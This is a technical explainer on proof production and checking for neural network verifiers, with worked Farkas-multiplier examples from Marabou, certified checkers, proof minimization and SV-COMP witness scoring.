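A pipeline that reads every verdict correctly still depends on the verifier being right. A "violated" verdict is easy to check because it comes with a counterexample. Anyone can run the network on that input and check the output in a fraction of a second, without using the verifier's code. A "proved" verdict covers infinitely many inputs, so no run can confirm it. Running the same verifier again repeats any bug, and a second verifier helps only if the two share no code. Formally verifying the verifier's own program would remove this doubt, but *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) judges this close to infeasible for a mature tool.

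A verifier can record its reasoning in enough detail for a small separate program, a proof checker, to validate every step. The verifier then takes the learner's role, proposing a proof that the checker accepts or rejects, so users only have to trust the checker. Re-checking a sum-of-squares certificate in exact arithmetic follows the same principle.

### A recorded proof for a network with two units

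In 2022, Isac and colleagues added recorded proofs to the verifier Marabou. Their example network has two inputs, x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1, and two ReLU units. If b stands for a unit's input and f for its output, the network computes:

- b₁ = x₁ − x₂ and f₁ = ReLU(b₁);
- b₂ = −2f₁ and f₂ = ReLU(b₂);
- y = f₂.

The claim is that the output y never lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Marabou adds the violation, 0.25 ≤ y ≤ 0.5, to the constraints and tries to show that no values satisfy them all. Only the ReLU units are nonlinear, and Marabou removes this nonlinearity by splitting each unit into two cases. A unit with input b and output f is either off, with b ≤ 0 and f = 0, or on, with b ≥ 0 and f = b.

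Splitting on the first unit, and then on the second where the first is on, gives a tree with three leaves. Each leaf contains only linear equations and bounds. To prove that these have no solution, it is enough to give one multiplier for each equation. For the leaf where both units are on, the multipliers are:

| Equation | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ − b₁ = 0 | −2 |
| −2f₁ − b₂ = 0 | 1 |
| f₂ − y = 0 | 0 |
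| b₁ − f₁ = 0 | −2 |
| b₂ − f₂ = 0 | 0 |

Multiplying and adding gives −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ = 0. But x₁ is at least 2, x₂ is at most 1 and b₂ is at least 0, so the left side is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2 and cannot equal 0. Where the first unit is off, multiplying the first equation by −1 gives −x₁ + x₂ + b₁ = 0, whose left side is at most −1. In the remaining leaf, f₂ is 0 and y is at least 0.25, so f₂ − y is at most −0.25.

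Farkas' lemma, a standard theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a leaf has no solution. Marabou records them as it works. In the leaf with both units on, it derives b₁ ≥ 1 from the first equation and then f₁ ≥ 1 from the fourth, and it records a multiplier of 1 for each of these equations. The second equation then gives b₂ ≤ −2, which changes both multipliers to −2 and contradicts b₂ ≥ 0.

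Some of Marabou's steps are not linear combinations. For instance, if f = ReLU(b) and f is at most 5, then b is also at most 5. Marabou stores such a step as a lemma, with the name of the rule it applied and the multipliers that prove the starting bound.

### What the checker does

The checker walks through the tree from the top:

1. It compares the equations, bounds and ReLU units at the root with the query.
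2. At each split, it confirms that the two branches are the "on" and "off" cases of a unit in the query, and updates the bounds for each.
3. For each lemma, it checks the multipliers and confirms that the rule is on a fixed list.
4. At each leaf, it multiplies, adds, inserts the bounds and requires a negative result.

The check never searches or divides. A tree with a missing branch fails the second step, so the check would catch a verifier that lost a piece during branch and bound.

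The multipliers don't have to be exactly the ones the verifier intended. Suppose rounding changed the −2 in the fourth row to −1.9. The sum would then be −2x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.1b₁ − 0.1f₁ − b₂. Since b₁ is at most 4 and f₁ at least 0, this is at most −1.6, so the leaf still has a valid proof. With −1 in that row, the upper limit would be +2 and the checker would reject the leaf, even though it has no solution. Bad multipliers can therefore make the checker reject a leaf that has no solution, but they cannot make it accept one that does if its own arithmetic is exact.

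### What checking has found so far

Isac and colleagues tested their method on 180 queries about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Marabou returned "unsat" for 113 of them, with proofs containing more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The checker rejected 77 leaves in 16 queries. They then passed each rejected leaf to cvc5, an SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic, which confirmed within 20 seconds that the leaf had no solution. Marabou's proofs for those leaves were faulty, but its verdicts were right.

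Recording the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them took less time than solving the queries. Marabou ran without the bound-tightening components that could not yet record proofs, so the 5.7% probably leaves out the slowdown from disabling them.

No proof checker seems to have exposed a wrong "proved" verdict from a neural network verifier. This is only mildly reassuring, because the known wrong verdicts came from configurations that recorded no proof to check. Marabou's wrong verdicts on vision transformers relied on Gurobi, and the 2022 proof-production method covers only piecewise-linear units, which excludes parts of a transformer.

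### Checkers that come with a proof

Marabou's checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out. It could therefore suffer from the rounding errors it is supposed to detect. In 64-bit arithmetic, 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.2 gives about −3 × 10⁻¹⁷. A checker that accepted any negative result would accept a leaf whose true upper limit is 0 and which may have a solution.

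*Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) began work on a replacement. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025) completed one that computes with exact numbers, described in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. Imandra is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so they could prove a theorem about the same program that they run. They proved that if the checker accepts a tree, the constraints at its root have no solution. The proof uses Farkas' lemma to show that the constraints at each leaf have no solution. It also shows that any solution of a parent's constraints satisfies the constraints of at least one child, so a solution at the root would also satisfy the constraints of some leaf.

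They compared average times on two sets of queries:

| | Collision avoidance (137 ReLU units) | Robot navigation (32 ReLU units) |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs checked | 276 | 180 |
| Marabou solves the query | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Marabou's own checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Verified checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

Both checkers accepted all 456 proofs. The verified checker took more than four times as long as Marabou took to find the proof, and roughly 900 to 8,000 times as long as the C++ checker. Desmartin and colleagues attribute the slowness partly to exact arithmetic and partly to storing everything in plain lists, which suit theorem proving better than fast execution. They left out 50 proofs of 5 megabytes or more and switched off the ReLU lemmas, which the verified checker did not support.

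### Shrinking the proofs

Proofs can fill the computer's memory before the verifier finishes. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes how to shrink them by deleting lemmas. The verifier Marabou stores every lemma as it derives it, and many play no part in any contradiction. The method starts from each finished leaf, traces back through the lemmas that supplied its bounds and the lemmas those depend on, and deletes the lemmas it never reaches.

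It then looks for lemmas that a leaf uses but doesn't need. In one example, a leaf's sum is at most −2, partly because a lemma lowered one of the bounds from 1 to 0. Without the lemma, the sum is at most −1, which is still negative, so the lemma can be removed.

As printed, the algorithm also deletes a lemma when doing so uses up the entire margin. The sum could then reach 0, and the checker would reject the leaf. Like a bad multiplier, this error in the minimizer can make the checker reject a proof but cannot make it accept a false claim.

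The version that Isac, Refaeli and colleagues rate best cut proof size by 37–82% and checking time by 30–88%, for 7–20% more running time on most benchmarks. Size here is the number of multiplier lists in a proof, and all figures are averages:

| Benchmark | Proof size | Checking time | Change in solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 53,145 | 66.4 s → 8.2 s | +8.4% |
| cersyve | 163,592 → 51,493 | 13.8 s → 2.8 s | +20.2% |
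| CORA | 49,202 → 11,550 | 1,633 s → 365 s | +10.0% |
| MaxLeaky | 55,343 → 34,847 | 2.7 s → 1.9 s | −1.4% |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 → 8,027 | 0.32 s → 0.11 s | +7.3% |
| safeNLP | 55,067 → 10,063 | 5.9 s → 1.0 s | +8.1% |

On CORA, a set of image-classifier queries, checking the original proofs took longer than finding them, so the checking time saved far exceeds the extra solving time.

The averages include only queries that every version solved, which hides the effect on memory. With 16 gigabytes, the original method ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries and solved 123. Deleting unreached lemmas alone eliminated the memory failures and raised the number solved to 151. Adding the second step lowered that number to 148 or 140, depending on the version.

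Marabou produced proofs for five of the six valid learned certificates in cersyve and ran out of memory on the sixth, under a 2-gigabyte limit. Acceptance of these five no longer depends on the verifier's search, but it still depends on Marabou's floating-point checker, because the verified checker could not yet handle lemmas, which the minimization removes.

### Witnesses in the software verification competition

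The Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) includes evidence in its scoring. Beyer and Strejček report in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* that the 2026 edition ran 61 verifiers on 36,402 tasks with C programs. A verifier that finds an error submits a violation witness, which helps another tool reproduce the failure. A verifier that reports that a program is correct submits a correctness witness, which can contain invariants such as "s = 2i and i ≤ n" for the loop that computes 2n. Separate tools called validators then try to confirm or refute the witness. In 2026, 16 validators for C processed 229,118 witnesses from the verifiers.

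A correct "true" verdict earns 2 points if a validator confirms the witness and nothing if none does. A wrong one loses 32 points. The organizers know the expected answer to every task, so this penalty doesn't depend on another tool finding the error. Without the witness requirement, guessing "true" would gain points on average whenever fewer than 1 program in 17 was faulty, which is close to the threshold of 1 in 16 in the neural network competition. The requirement removes most of this gain. A guess with an empty witness can presumably still succeed, but only if a validator proves the program without help.

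For 2026 the organizers cut the computing time allowed for validating a correctness witness from 15 minutes to 5, while verifiers still get 15. They want witnesses that make the proof substantially easier to repeat.

Validators have to prove the invariants themselves, not just check arithmetic, so they can contain the same kinds of bugs as verifiers. SV-COMP therefore scores them too. Because nobody knows the right answer for most witnesses, the organizers have the validators vote, and the vote counts if at least two validators reach a verdict and at least 75% of them agree. The vote can be wrong when validators share code. A verifier needs only one confirmation to earn its points, and a team may enter the same tool as both verifier and validator.

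Correctness witnesses also don't exist for every kind of task. The 2026 rules required none for memory safety or for programs that rely on arrays, floating-point numbers or heap memory. For concurrent programs and termination, validators examined witnesses on a trial basis, with no effect on scores.

The Termination Competition, in which tools try to prove that programs always stop, has stricter certified categories, where a proof counts only if a verified checker accepts it. The best-known such checker is CeTA, whose code the proof assistant Isabelle generates from a formal development that includes its correctness proof. Tools in these categories can use only the proof techniques that the checker supports, so they may solve fewer problems than in the ordinary categories.

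### Errors that a valid proof leaves in place

A proof checker confirms that the recorded constraints have no solution. Whether those constraints describe the right problem is a separate matter.

Re-checking cannot detect a weak specification. For example, the proof that the ladder program returns a nonnegative number is correct, so any checker should accept it. Re-checking also cannot detect rounding on the deployed computer or a wrong model, such as the network that imitates the quadrotor in the LSNC-ReLU benchmark.

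Errors made before the proof starts are harder to notice because they look like part of the problem statement. If a verifier misreads the stride of an average-pooling layer, it encodes the wrong equations and then produces a valid proof about them. Checking the multipliers in exact arithmetic would not reveal the error.

Wrong starting bounds have the same effect. Isac and colleagues add a few bounds to their two-unit network example, including −0.5 ≤ b₁ ≤ 0.5. But b₁ is x₁ − x₂, which lies between 1 and 4. With the added bound, −x₁ + x₂ + b₁ is at most −0.5 before any split, though it must equal 0, so the constraints contradict each other whatever the claim is. The network outputs 0 for every permitted input, yet a checker that took these bounds as given would also accept a proof that it never outputs 0. The wrong bound does no harm in the example because the three leaves above don't use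 the added bounds.

Real verifiers also calculate such bounds before the search begins. The theorem of Desmartin and colleagues covers the equations and bounds at the root, including the calculated ones, so it does not rule out a mistake in calculating them. Marabou's preprocessing, which simplifies the query, runs before proof recording starts. In Desmartin and colleagues' experiments, preprocessing sometimes settled a query by itself, and Marabou then produced no proof.

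A checker could close much of this gap by reading the original network file and deriving the equations and starting bounds itself. But if it reused the verifier's code for reading the file, any mistake in that code would affect both programs.

### Why most network verifiers record no proofs

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that recording proofs slows a verifier down because the proofs take up memory and the verifier has to switch off every optimization that the proof format doesn't cover. One such optimization replaces the network with a smaller one whose possible outputs include all those of the original. The paper proposes a two-part proof for this case, one part showing that the claim holds for the smaller network and the other that the smaller network's outputs do include all those of the original. It formalizes the second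 part for Marabou and the tool CORA.

The leading verifiers depend on bound propagation, which has no comparable proof format in use. A single ReLU unit would be easy to check, because its upper line only has to be at or above the true output at both ends of the input range. Curved units such as tanh need a harder argument. The amount of data is a problem too. If a verifier recomputed its lines for 10,000 units in each of 100,000 pieces, a complete record would contain a billion sets of lines.

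*TorchLean* (2026) instead implements bound propagation inside Lean. Its simplest method, which propagates ranges through the network, has a soundness proof. Work to rebuild the full α,β-CROWN system in Lean, including its optimized bounds and branch and bound, is still in progress.

Tools that give statistical answers have no ordinary proof to record. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* predicts that certificates for these tools will need formal libraries for probability theory.

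The neural network verification competition gives developers little reason to accept these burdens, since the 2026 rules that Ladner and colleagues describe still award full points for a "holds" verdict without evidence. The organizers hope to require proofs, which would stop tools from earning points by guessing. Marabou's 2023 answers on vision transformers would have earned nothing under that requirement. However, requiring proofs on every benchmark at once would shut out most current entrants. Based on the other two competitions, the organizers could start gradually, either with a separate certified ranking or by requiring evidence only on benchmarks where a checker exists.

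Recorded proofs may also help the verifier. A proof shows which constraints made a case impossible, and a verifier can skip later cases that are impossible for the same reason. SAT and SMT solvers already do this through clause learning. *PICID* (2025) applies the idea to neural networks, using the same trees and multipliers that a checker would read.
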